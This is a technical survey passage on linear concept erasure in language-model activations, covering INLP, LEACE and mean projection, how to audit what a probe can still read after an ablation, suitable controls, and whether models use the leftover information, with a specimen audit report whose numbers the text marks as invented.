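Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, reached the same direction with a simpler method, mean projection, which uses ordinary one-direction ablation to remove the difference between the class averages. The following year, *LEACE* proved that removing this difference guarantees linear guardedness.

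A repeat of the 2020 experiments on word embeddings used 7,500 words in each class. For male-biased against female-biased words, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 steps to reach 50.51%. With neutral words as a third class, deleting two mean differences, in line with the K − 1 rule, reduced accuracy to 34.18%, where guessing would give 33.3%. INLP needed 12 steps to reach 34.9%.

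Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute INLP's slow progress to its classifier, a support vector machine. This classifier finds the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends only on points near the edge of each class, even though most of the data usually lies in the interior. Deleting that direction makes perfect classification impossible but can still leave a very good classification. The Gaussian example shows that even a probe that uses the full distribution can give the wrong direction.

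An informal experiment with GPT-2 suggests that the same thing happens to the activations inside a transformer. Halfway through the model's 48 layers, a linear classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After the classifier's direction was deleted, a new classifier still scored 90%. Deleting a direction found with RLACE instead reduced accuracy to about 50%. The cosine between the two directions was 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, so even a direction that clearly resembled the effective one removed very little. Deleting the RLACE direction also made the model sometimes write "she" where "he" fitted better, while deleting the classifier's direction barely changed its text. The experiment covered only one other concept, left-wing versus right-wing politics, with the same outcome.

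### What the number of steps does not measure

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, because INLP needed to remove so many. They revised this after their RLACE results showed that removing a single direction was enough to keep every linear classifier they tried from predicting gender. INLP needs more steps because of how it chooses directions. Each step deletes a direction that separates the classes well, but that direction may contain only a small part of the gap between the class means. The next probe then uses the rest of the gap to separate the classes.

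Parity has two values, so deleting one direction should be enough on the data used to find it. But when Jiang ran INLP on parity in five kinds of small model with 128 coordinates per activation, it deleted between 66 and 100 directions on average, and the experiment's limit was 100. In one of the models, an older type of network called an LSTM, a new probe still scored 86% after 100 deletions. Jiang also tried deleting all K − 1 directions spanned by a probe's weights at once, and refitted probes still recovered the concept. The theorem requires the same number of directions, but it takes them from the differences between the class means instead of the probe's weights.

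Some of INLP's later steps may have little to do with the concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues examined a side effect of the 2020 experiment, in which 35 steps of INLP raised the agreement between the embedding and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the increase came between steps 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. Applying one mean projection and then removing 34 random directions gave almost the same agreement, 0.478 on average. The improvement therefore probably came from reducing the number of dimensions, not from INLP finding subtler traces of gender.

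Although deleting one direction removes gender, the model may still store gender across many dimensions. Any two-class concept has a single mean difference, however widely the model has spread the information. Suppose a hundred coordinates each hold the value of a concept plus their own independent noise. The model has stored the concept a hundred times, but the class averages still differ along only one direction, and once that direction is deleted, no linear probe can read the concept.

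This also changes how to read the earlier result on "a" and "an", where deleting a classifier's direction reduced a new classifier to chance. By the theorem, the classifier's direction must have been close to the mean difference. That closeness depends on the spread of the embeddings as much as on the concept, and it does not show that the information occupies one dimension.

If a refitted probe recovers a concept after a one-direction ablation, the simplest explanation is that the researcher removed the wrong direction. The result is weak evidence that the concept is unusually redundant or hard to remove. Researchers should at least repeat the test with the mean-difference direction before drawing that conclusion.

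### Where the guarantee stops

Linear guardedness is defined by expected loss, so a linear threshold can still classify a guarded concept accurately. Suppose nine out of ten French sentences have the value 1 on some coordinate and the tenth has the value −9, while all English sentences have the value 0. Both languages average 0, so the coordinate linearly guards the concept. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of sentences correctly if the two languages are equally common. A probe trained with a convex loss won't find this threshold, because the outliers would add too much loss.

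Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognise that mean projection is sensitive to outliers. They propose replacing the mean with a high-dimensional version of the median, which a few extreme points cannot shift far. They prove that this is close to the best any single projection can do in the worst case, but they recommend the mean in practice because the median takes too much computation in high dimensions. Making the means equal does not stop nonlinear probes. On the word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection.

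The guarantee also applies only to the distribution over which the class means are taken. Researchers estimate those means from a sample, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that guardedness then holds on that sample but not automatically on new data. Testing a probe on the same sample is uninformative, because a probe trained on it to the optimum with the standard logistic loss will output a constant score by construction.

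How much this matters depends on how precisely we can estimate the mean difference from the sample. In the Gaussian example, suppose the estimate is (0, 20) instead of (2, 20). Its direction is off by less than six degrees, but deleting it leaves coordinate 1 untouched, and a new probe scores 84%. A small error can leave a lot of information if it falls in a direction where the activations vary little.

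In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) measured what a probe could still read from new data after each deletion. They recorded activations from three language models with up to 8 billion parameters while the models followed instructions to display or avoid a trait, such as sycophancy or humour. They fitted each deletion on 120 activations, trained a new probe on 40 others and tested it on a further 40, with different questions in each set. The table gives averages over seven traits and the three models.

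| Deletion | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| LEACE, 1 direction | 66.3% |
| INLP, 20 directions | 66.9% |
| Random, 1 direction | 89.3% |
| Random, 20 directions | 89.1% |

One well-chosen direction did as much as twenty of INLP's. But the new probes still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. The estimated mean difference was probably too imprecise to remove the whole gap, because there were far fewer examples than coordinates.

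Mean-difference directions are fairly stable compared with some alternatives. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted a mean-difference direction for derailing on each half of its data, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.82. For directions from ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor while penalising large weights, the cosine was only 0.29, although they separated new examples about equally well. A cosine of 0.82 is still an angle of 35 degrees, so the two mean-difference directions can't both be exactly right.

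Activations can have different distributions at different layers and token positions. Averages from the last token of each prompt at layer 10 therefore don't guarantee erasure at earlier tokens or at layer 20. Editing one layer also shifts the activations in all later ones, so when *LEACE* erases a concept throughout a model, it fits the edits in order and computes each layer's averages only after applying the edits to earlier layers.

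Even on the original data, the guarantee covers the dataset as a whole and not the groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a classifier may be unable to detect gender across a whole dataset of biographies but still detect it among the nurses alone. This conflict between protecting the whole dataset and protecting each group is unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove, whenever the concept is associated with another label that the activations are supposed to keep.

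Suppose 20% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 5% of the men are, and suppose an edit has made the average activations of women and men equal within each profession. The overall average for women is then 20% of the nurses' average plus 80% of the average for everyone else. For men, the shares are 5% and 95%. The overall averages for women and men therefore differ by 0.15 times the difference between the averages for nurses and non-nurses. This gap disappears only if nurses and non-nurses have the same average, in which case a linear probe can no longer read the profession. An edit that preserves the profession can therefore hide gender overall or within each profession, but not both.

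He and colleagues found such leftovers when they applied LEACE to four vision models' encodings of face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among images that shared the other attribute. In a set of chest X-rays, they erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Across all patients, a classifier using the edited encodings did worse at identifying those with tubes than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

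## How is the residual subspace examined?

An audit checks what information about a concept remains after an ablation, such as deleting one probe's direction. It has six steps. Mistakes in the first two are the most dangerous because they can make an ablation look successful in every later measurement.

### 1. Read and edit the same activations

The probe must use the same activations that the ablation edits. A model's code often holds several similar activation tensors (arrays of numbers) for each layer, such as the residual stream before the layer, the stream after it, and a normalised (rescaled) copy. If a researcher finds a direction in one tensor and deletes it from another, the probe and the ablation apply to different quantities. The code still runs, so the mistake is easy to miss.

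Jiang describes two examples. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each layer returns its own output separately from the residual stream it received, and the stream after the layer is the sum of the two. Someone who saves only the stream it received gets the activations from one layer earlier, with an error of 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the model and over 90% at either end. In Pythia, a family of transformers, the usual option for saving activations returns a normalised tensor for the last layer, while an ablation typically edits the layer's output before normalisation.

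Jiang solves this by using one tensor throughout, the residual stream immediately after a layer and before any final normalisation, and running every probe and edit through the same code. Earlier, with mismatched tensors, a pretrained Mamba appeared to have no layer where deleting the probe's direction did much harm. With matching tensors, deleting it at layer 19 removed 46% of the model's above-chance accuracy at tracking bracket depth.

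The choice of layer also needs a rule, because several layers may tie for the best probe score. When Jiang trained small models on bracket depth, probes scored 100% at two to four layers in a row. In a four-layer Mamba, the layer selected as best was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Deletion removed 12–14% of above-chance accuracy at layer 2 and none at layer 3. An average over the runs would therefore have suggested a difference between the models that came only from the choice of layer. Jiang now takes the earliest layer that scores within half a percentage point of the best.

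### 2. Split the data three ways

An audit needs one set of examples for fitting the ablation, another for training probes, and a third for testing them.

The audit needs three separate data sets to compute the direction, train the new probe, and test that probe. Suppose a researcher instead computes the mean-difference direction on set A, deletes it, trains a new probe on the edited set A, and tests the probe on set B. The deletion makes the class averages in set A exactly equal, whatever the model represents. A probe trained to the optimum on the edited set A therefore learns to give a constant answer, and it scores at chance on set B even if set B still contains a usable gap between the classes.

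Fitting the ablation on all the data before splitting it can make a probe systematically wrong on the held-out half. If the class averages are equal over the whole dataset, a gap between them in one half must be offset by an opposite gap in the other. A probe trained on the first half then learns a rule that points the wrong way on the second, so accuracy clearly below chance is a sign of this error.

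Measuring the gap directly has the same problem. Deleting the mean difference makes the gap zero by construction on the fitting data, so a remaining gap can appear only in held-out data.

Related examples should stay in the same set. Jiang's datasets contain many token positions from each sequence, so Jiang assigns whole sequences to the training or test set before separating the positions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses pairs of similar sentences, only one of which expresses a given concept, and keeps each pair together so that the test set doesn't contain near-copies of training sentences.

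Someone should also check by hand that the labels mean what their name suggests. Henry reports that human raters found problems with three of 17 concepts. For "moral valence", the sentences meant to lack the concept were morally bad instead of neutral. A probe can separate such pairs perfectly by detecting good versus bad, but an audit would then only show whether that contrast had survived.

### 3. Refit the probe

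The main measurement is a new probe's accuracy on the projected activations. The training settings matter because low accuracy can result from a badly trained probe as well as from a successful deletion. In one of Jiang's tests, too strong a penalty on large weights cut a probe's accuracy from 97.8% to 41.8% with no ablation.

The risk is greater after an ablation, which may leave only a small gap between the class averages. A probe needs large weights to use a small gap, so a penalty that worked well on the original activations can hide it. It is safer to choose the penalty again for the edited activations, using part of the probe-training set, and to discard any run in which training did not converge.

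The choice of baseline also matters. Jiang's bracket-depth task has eleven possible answers, so uniform guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. But depth depends on a bracket's position in the string, and guessing from position alone is right 24.2% of the time. An accuracy of 24% may therefore reflect no information about depth beyond what position implies.

Standardising the activations creates a further problem. Researchers often subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation before training a probe, so that training treats all coordinates alike. If the probe learns the weights w_z on standardised coordinates, and σ lists the standard deviations, the equivalent weights on the raw activations are

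w = w_z / σ,

dividing coordinate by coordinate. Deleting w_z from the raw activations would remove a different direction from the one the probe used.

Dividing by σ is the correct conversion, but it gives the most weight to coordinates that barely vary. In the earlier Gaussian example, the two coordinates have overall standard deviations of about 1.41 and 14.1. After standardising, they are equally useful, so the probe weights them equally, as (1, 1). Converting back gives (10, 1), the direction whose deletion barely changed the activations. The variance of the activations along this direction is only 5.9, compared with an average of 101 over all directions.

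Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and treats any ratio below three as too low to draw a conclusion from a single-direction ablation. In most cases, the ratio was in the tens. For a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, it averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Deleting the direction removed 0.02% of that model's above-chance accuracy, but because the ratio was so low, this doesn't show that parity is unimportant at that layer.

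### 4. Measure the remaining gaps between class averages

A researcher cannot tell from probe accuracy where the remaining information lies, so the next step is to compute the class averages of the projected activations on held-out data. With two classes, the researcher measures the length of the difference between the averages. With more classes, the researcher computes the singular values of PΣ_XZ, the matrix that must be zero for linear guardedness. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Each nonzero singular value of PΣ_XZ corresponds to a separate direction in the residual subspace along which the class averages still differ, and K classes can have at most K − 1 such directions.

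On a finite sample, these values are never exactly zero. Suppose the activations have 768 coordinates with a variance of 1 within each class, and the test set has 100 examples per class. Even if the true averages are equal, each coordinate of the measured gap has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. The measured gap will therefore have a length of about √(768 × 0.02) ≈ 3.9, which a reader could mistake for a substantial remainder.

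Shuffling the labels shows how large a gap to expect from noise. The researcher keeps the projected activations fixed, reassigns the labels at random, and recomputes the largest singular value, perhaps 999 times. If m of N shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (m + 1) / (N + 1).

The shuffling should preserve the structure of the data. With translated sentence pairs, for example, it should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

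The length of a gap is also a poor measure of how useful it is to a probe. A probe can easily use a gap of 2 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but hardly at all if the standard deviation is 50. The measurement is therefore worth repeating on whitened activations, which have equal variance in every remaining direction. Whitening requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which takes many more examples than coordinates.

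### 5. Run principal component analysis on paired differences

If the data come in matched pairs, the researcher can subtract one activation in each pair from the other after the projection. Let dᵢ be the French activation minus the English activation for sentence i. The subtraction cancels much of what the two versions share, such as topic, which makes small differences between the languages easier to see. Principal component analysis of the dᵢ then finds the directions along which these differences are largest.

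The average of the differences, μ, is exactly the remaining gap between the class averages. If C is the covariance matrix of the differences, then the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ is

C + μμᵀ.

Uncentred principal component analysis finds the leading direction of this sum. When the gap is large compared with the variation between pairs, the leading direction is close to μ. After a successful deletion, μ is small, and the leading direction mostly reflects C, the variation between pairs. For instance, that direction might track how much longer the French version is.

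Henry compared principal-component and mean-difference directions on unedited activations from six models, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Where the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, their AUROCs differed by 0.003 on average. Where it was below 0.90, the principal component's AUROC was 0.139 lower.

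A large principal component after an ablation isn't enough to show that the concept remains, so the next step is to check whether held-out pairs differ along it in a consistent direction. If the French version scores higher in 480 of 500 pairs, the component carries information about language. If it scores higher in about half of them, the component probably reflects something else, or at least carries no information about language that a linear probe could use on its own.

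### 6. Run INLP on what remains

The last step is to keep deleting directions and record how quickly new probes lose accuracy. INLP does this as follows, where each row of X is one activation.

```
Input:  training activations X and labels z
        held-out activations X_dev and labels z_dev
        baseline accuracy, margin, maximum number of directions
        Q, a matrix whose columns are the directions already deleted

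P = I − QQᵀ
repeat:
    train a linear probe with weights W on XP to predict z
    a = accuracy of this probe on X_dev P
    record (number of columns in Q, a)
    if a ≤ baseline + margin, stop: "reached baseline"
    if Q has the maximum number of columns, stop: "budget exhausted"
    make the rows of W perpendicular to Q and to one another
    scale them to length one and add them to Q as columns
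    P = I − QQᵀ
return P and the recorded accuracies
```

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for two classes, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones if the loss is convex and the probe's weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent then changes the weights by a multiple of some training activation. All the projected activations are perpendicular to the deleted directions, so the weights remain perpendicular to them too. The order of the deletions therefore doesn't matter, and the product of their projections is an orthogonal projection. It keeps the intersection of the probes' nullspaces, which is the set of vectors that every probe so far maps to zero.

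These conditions can fail in practice. For example, converting the weights back after standardising rescales each coordinate separately, which can tilt the new direction towards an old one. The pseudocode therefore explicitly makes the directions perpendicular. Ravfogel and colleagues instead add up the matrices that project onto each probe's weights and keep only the vectors that the sum maps to zero. This also avoids the rounding errors that build up from multiplying many projection matrices.

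"Null It Out" describes iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as continuing until no classifier can do better than guessing, but its algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds, 35 for word embeddings and 300 for BERT's encodings of biographies. For an audit, it is better to stop when held-out accuracy is close to chance, within a margin that allows for sampling noise. On 1,000 balanced test examples, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so with a margin of half a point, when the audit stops would depend largely on luck.

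An audit report should include whether the run ended because probe accuracy fell to chance or because it reached the limit on deleted directions. Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions for pretrained models with 768 coordinates, and accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. In the Mamba model, new probes still predicted parity with 63.5% accuracy after an average of 255 deletions.

A plot of accuracy against the number of deleted directions is more informative than the final count, which does not measure the dimension of the concept. The plot also lets readers compare models at the same number of deletions. Jiang compares models at 32 directions because their stopping points differ.

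Ravfogel and colleagues also have a variant for information that survives within groups. In each round, they train the classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession. Similarly, an auditor can train and test the refitted probe on one group at a time.

### The controls

A control for an ablation should match it in everything except the property being tested. The simplest control is to delete the same number of random directions, which shows the effect of losing that much of the space regardless of the concept.

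A random subspace of k dimensions in a d-dimensional space contains, on average, a share k/d of any fixed vector's squared length. This is because the vector's squared components along d random perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value. With 768 dimensions, the expected share is 0.13% for one direction and a third for 256, so removing a large random subspace also removes a good deal of whatever the model represents.

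A control ablation has to match the tested ablation in where the edits happen as well as in how many directions they delete. Henry first compared ablation at several chosen layers, 2.57 on average, with ablation at a single control layer, which was usually shallower. The chosen layers reduced class separation more in 94.5% of cases. When Henry gave every chosen layer its own control at a similar depth, the figure fell to 53.3%, which was indistinguishable from chance, and Henry withdrew the claim that the chosen layers were special.

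Random directions usually have much less variance than a concept's direction, so deleting them changes the activations less. A control with matched variance tests whether any equally large change would have the same effect. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, aiming for a difference of at most 20%. Deleting these reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% in all 32 cases. But most of the probe directions had tens of times the variance of a typical random direction, so close matches should be rare even among 10,000 draws. Jiang's procedure widens the 20% range when it finds too few matches, so some of the controls may have been poorly matched. Random mixtures of the leading principal components would make it easier to match the probe direction's variance.

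Unlabelled principal components are a harder control, because they test whether the labels contributed anything to the choice of directions. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, used a series of increasingly demanding controls of this kind. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model to find paths through small binary trees and found a six-dimensional subspace that encoded depth and distance in the tree. They then compared deleting it with deleting:

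- a random six-dimensional subspace;
- the top six principal components of activations across the model's written reasoning;
- the top six principal components of activations at the tokens that name tree nodes;
- the entire activation.

Deleting the labelled subspace reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the top components for the written reasoning, and slightly less than deleting those for the node tokens. A comparison with only the random subspace would have made the labelled one look more special than it was. The node-token control is very strict because Dawes and colleagues had reduced the activations to ten principal components before fitting their probes, and any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions. Keeping more than ten components improved their probes, so some information about the tree lay outside any subspace they could have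 deleted.

Control labels test the probe. If a probe is flexible enough to memorise its training data, high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activations. Jiang trained probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences, and on parity their average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This is good evidence that the test data had not leaked into training and that the baseline was right. It is a weaker check on flexibility, because a probe can't learn anything from shuffled labels that applies to new sequences, so even a very flexible one should score at the baseline.

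In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a better way to handle this, which Jiang adapted. Each word gets a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe that can memorise words will do well on these control labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the control labels shows how much of its performance memorisation can't explain.

The number of controls limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. With ten random directions, as in Henry's tests, the smallest possible p-value for a single comparison is 1/11, or about 0.09. Jiang's tests with 500 random directions can reach 0.002.

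### When two measures disagree

An ablation can greatly reduce one measure of a concept and leave another unchanged. One example is in version 2 of Henry's paper (August 2026), which covers 29 models and 17 concepts, with about 250 sentence pairs per concept. Henry deleted mean-difference directions at selected layers and measured class separation at the model's last layer. Class separation is the distance between the class averages divided by the overall spread within the classes.

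On average, deleting the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3%, and deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In each of the 472 combinations of model and concept that Henry included, deleting the concept's direction reduced separation more than deleting any of the ten random directions. The average leaves out 21 combinations in which the ablation did not reduce separation, mostly from two GPT-2 models. Henry warns against treating the ratio of these two averages as an effect size. The random effect is close to 1/d, where d is the model's width, so the ratio grows with width even if the ablation works no better.

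These results show that the effect is specific to the concept's direction, but not that the concept has become hard to read. Separation fell by an average of 38.6% in the study's two Gemma-2 models. But in one of them, gemma-2-2b, a probe's score on held-out data was 0.948 before the deletion and 0.95 after it. In GPT-2, the same kind of deletion lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry takes these probe scores from a companion paper.

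This can happen in the Gaussian example if we add a third coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and no information about the class. The gap between the class averages is √(2² + 20²) ≈ 20.1 and the overall spread is √(1 + 100 + 100) ≈ 14.2, so the separation is 1.42. Deleting coordinate 2 leaves a gap of 2 and a spread of about 10, which reduces the separation by 86%, to 0.20. The accuracy of the best linear probe falls only from 92% to 84%, because coordinate 1 is intact. Separation compares the gap with the spread in all directions, but a probe can give most of those directions zero weight.

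The estimated direction was also unreliable in gemma-2-2b. Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the mean-difference direction on each half. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.760 in gemma-2-2b, compared with 0.966–0.975 in seven other models. Henry thinks this is because Gemma-2 spreads the difference between paired sentences over many more directions, so estimating the average difference takes more data. A fitted curve suggests that gemma-2-2b would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable estimates, though Henry has not tested this. The split-half comparison takes little work and is worth doing before any ablation that uses a mean difference.

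Even with a single measure, the result can depend on the threshold. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper, counts how often an ablation reduces separation by more than a given threshold, and compares layers in what it calls gentle zones with layers far from any peak in separation. Reductions of more than 5 percentage points are about 1.7 times as frequent in the gentle zones as in the distant layers, and reductions of more than 50 points are about 20 times as frequent. The paper notes that the comparison is partly circular, because separation also determines how the layers are grouped.

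Henry's other main finding is that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. For each stretch of layers around a peak in separation, Henry compared the mean-difference directions at the first and last layers. The absolute cosine between them averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 model-concept pairs.

Noise is unlikely to explain most of this, since two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in most models tested. But Henry measured this at the peak, and estimates at the first layer of a stretch are probably noisier. The average also depends on how the method divides the layers, because longer stretches allow more change.

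With a cosine of 0.285, deleting the direction from the first layer of a stretch would remove only about 8% of the squared length of the gap at the last layer. An audit at one layer therefore doesn't apply to another, and a study that takes a direction from one layer and deletes it at all the others, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did, has reason to check the remainder at every layer.

### Concepts with many values

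Most of these tests assume that a concept has two or a few values. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and years. It compares ten methods for finding a concept's representation, using six concepts and four language models. The representations include single directions, subspaces of up to 16 dimensions, and curves.

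The benchmark judges a representation by what a model writes when its activations move towards points in that representation. For most of the subspace methods, the representation is a set of points Lq + b, where the columns of L are directions, q holds the coordinates along them, and b is an offset, the average activation for the concept. The test chooses q at random to get a point s and replaces the model's activation h by

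h' = (1 − α)h + αs,

where α sets the strength of the edit. The model then answers a question that has nothing to do with the concept. Each representation goes through this 30 times for each of five test questions.

Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the answers cover, for example, different animals and categories of animal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, which is low if any of them is low, so a method that only produces dogs can't score well. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.2, for instance, have an ordinary mean of 1.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.62. To test whether methods generalise, Appapogu and colleagues also withheld some animals, or a whole category such as mammals, when fitting the representations.

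| Method, on Gemma-3-1B | Score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Subspace from differences between class averages | 1.59 |
| Subspace from principal components | 1.58 |
| Random points around the average activation | 1.39 |
| Single mean-difference direction | 1.04 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |

Subspaces did better than single directions, but much of the advantage came from the offset. Random points around the average activation, with no learned directions, outscored every single-direction method on this model. The random points did much worse on the other three models, so the directions matter too. No method consistently beat asking the model for the concept, which worked better on the larger models.

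These scores don't directly apply to an audit. Appapogu and colleagues say that, ideally, directions orthogonal to a complete representation contain no further information about the concept, but the benchmark doesn't test this. A subspace could produce a wide variety of animals even if the residual subspace held a second copy of the same information.

Adding a fixed offset to every activation can change what a model writes, but it has no effect on what a refitted probe can detect. The subspace methods learn only from examples of the concept, so their directions separate one animal from another. The information that a text concerns animals at all may lie mostly in the offset. Deleting the directions might therefore remove the difference between lions and sparrows but still let a probe detect that the text is about an animal. An audit of a concept with many values should test for both the concept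 and its specific value.

### A specimen report

The model, the data and all the numbers in this example are invented.

**Question.** Does deleting one direction make the language of a sentence, French or English, unreadable to linear probes?

The activations come from the residual stream immediately after layer 8 of 12, at the last token, and have 768 coordinates. The probes and the ablation use the same tensor.

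The data are 2,500 English sentences with French translations. Of these pairs, 1,000 are used to fit the ablations and the frozen probe, 1,000 to train the refitted probes and run INLP, and 500 for testing. A sentence and its translation are always in the same set. The mean-difference directions computed from two halves of the fitting pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

| Measurement (invented) | No deletion | Probe's direction | Mean difference | Random direction |
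|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, test pairs | 99.4% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 99.4% |
| Refitted probe, test pairs | 99.4% | 99.1% | 68.4% | 99.4% |
| Gap between averages, fitting pairs | 6.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Gap between averages, test pairs | 6.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Further INLP directions to reach 53% | 58 | 57 | 9 | 58 |

Control probes trained on shuffled labels score between 46.5% and 53.6%. After the mean difference is deleted, 999 shuffles of the test labels give gaps between 0.7 and 1.1. The measured gap of 1.2 is larger than all of them, so its p-value is 0.001. The variance along the probe's direction is 0.8 times the variance along a typical random direction. This is too low to interpret any test of the model's behaviour that deletes only this direction.

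Deleting the probe's direction disabled the frozen probe but removed almost no linearly readable information about language. Deleting the mean difference removed most of it, but a new probe still identified the language of 68.4% of test sentences, so language is not linearly guarded on new data. The amount of information left is about what one would expect from error in estimating the mean difference, so the next step is to repeat the audit with more fitting pairs. The audit did not test nonlinear probes or whether the model uses the remaining information.

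## Does the model use what is left behind?

A refitted probe can show that a concept is still readable after an ablation, but not that later layers use it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs. One shortcut is to delete one more direction from the residual subspace and check whether the model's behavior changes. Experiments by Jiang show that useful information can remain even when the behavior stays the same.

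### One deletion against a hundred

Jiang trained small models on three tasks that involve tracking something along a string. In the first, the model reports the parity of the string so far. In the second, each symbol either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model reports which of the six possible arrangements results. In the third, it reports how many brackets are open, up to ten. The five kinds of model, each with four layers, were a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, which carry a running memory from one symbol to the next. Jiang trained each kind of model four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs.

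The damage from a deletion is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A model that falls from 100% to 75% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, has lost half.

On parity and permutations, Jiang ran INLP until new probes scored at chance or it had deleted 100 of the 128 directions. Deleting the whole INLP subspace reduced performance by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Deleting only the original probe's direction reduced it by 0–4.9%, which alone would suggest that the models hardly use the concept. The table gives the averages for parity.

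| Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss, INLP | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% | 2.4% |

If deleting one more direction has no effect, that doesn't show that the residual subspace is exhausted. Suppose 100 coordinates each hold y, which is +1 or −1, and a later layer adds them up and works only if the absolute value of the sum is at least 10. Deleting one coordinate only lowers that value from 100 to 99. A researcher could delete 90 coordinates in turn without changing the model's behaviour, and the 91st deletion would break the model. Larger deletions can mislead in the same way. Jiang deleted 100 random directions out of 128 in the LSTM, and its performance on parity didn't drop.

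The figures for single directions need some caution, because an appendix to the same paper gives larger drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The contrast with INLP is still large for the transformer but much less clear for Mamba, because Mamba's INLP loss of 46.4% has a standard deviation of 39.6 points across only four runs.

### Readable but unused, and the reverse

After 100 INLP deletions, the LSTM's accuracy on parity was about 52%, although a new probe could still read parity from the same activations with 86% accuracy. The model's output stage has fixed weights, so it fails as a frozen probe would. The low accuracy shows that the output stage depended on what INLP deleted, but not that the deletions removed all information about parity.

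In one Mamba run, by contrast, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4% after INLP had deleted only 23 directions, and the model still solved the task just as well. Jiang concludes that the model can solve the task even when parity can't be read linearly at that layer. But the probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, so they may have missed a small remaining gap between the two parity classes.

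This run is odd because the deletion took place after the model's last layer. On parity and permutations, in most of the models the concept is easy to read only there, and only a normalisation step and the output stage follow. The output stage is a linear classifier, so if no linear probe can read parity from the last layer, the output stage shouldn't be able to either, and a collapse is close to guaranteed. The parity results are therefore good evidence against the inference from a single null, but weak evidence about whether earlier layers compute with the concept.

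The bracket task is more informative on that point because the deletions came after the first, second or third layer, so later layers could still use what remained. The transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy when a single direction was deleted, though a refitted probe still scored 100%. INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every run, but deleting 100 random directions also lowered accuracy by between 31% and 64% on average. Jiang therefore compares the models at 32 directions. Deleting INLP's directions lowered accuracy by 83% in the transformer and by 56% and 67% in the two Mamba models, while deleting random ones lowered it by less than 4%. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU, where deleting 32 random directions lowered accuracy by 28% and 14%.

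The 66–100 deletions for parity probably reflect INLP's choice of directions, since deleting the mean difference alone should make a two-valued concept linearly unreadable. A sharper test would therefore be to delete only the mean difference after the last layer, which should bring the output stage close to chance and leave the other 127 dimensions intact. We can't infer the result of this test from the small losses caused by deleting a probe's direction.

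### Larger models and other layers

Jiang repeated the INLP test on two pretrained models, Pythia with 160 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million, after further training on the tasks. When INLP deleted up to 256 of 768 directions, performance on parity fell by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, with standard deviations of 35 and 19 points. Random deletions lowered it by only 2.4% and 1.3%. In most runs, new probes still beat chance when INLP reached its limit, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. The result for bracket depth was less clear in Pythia, because random deletions lowered performance by 42%, compared with 92% for INLP's.

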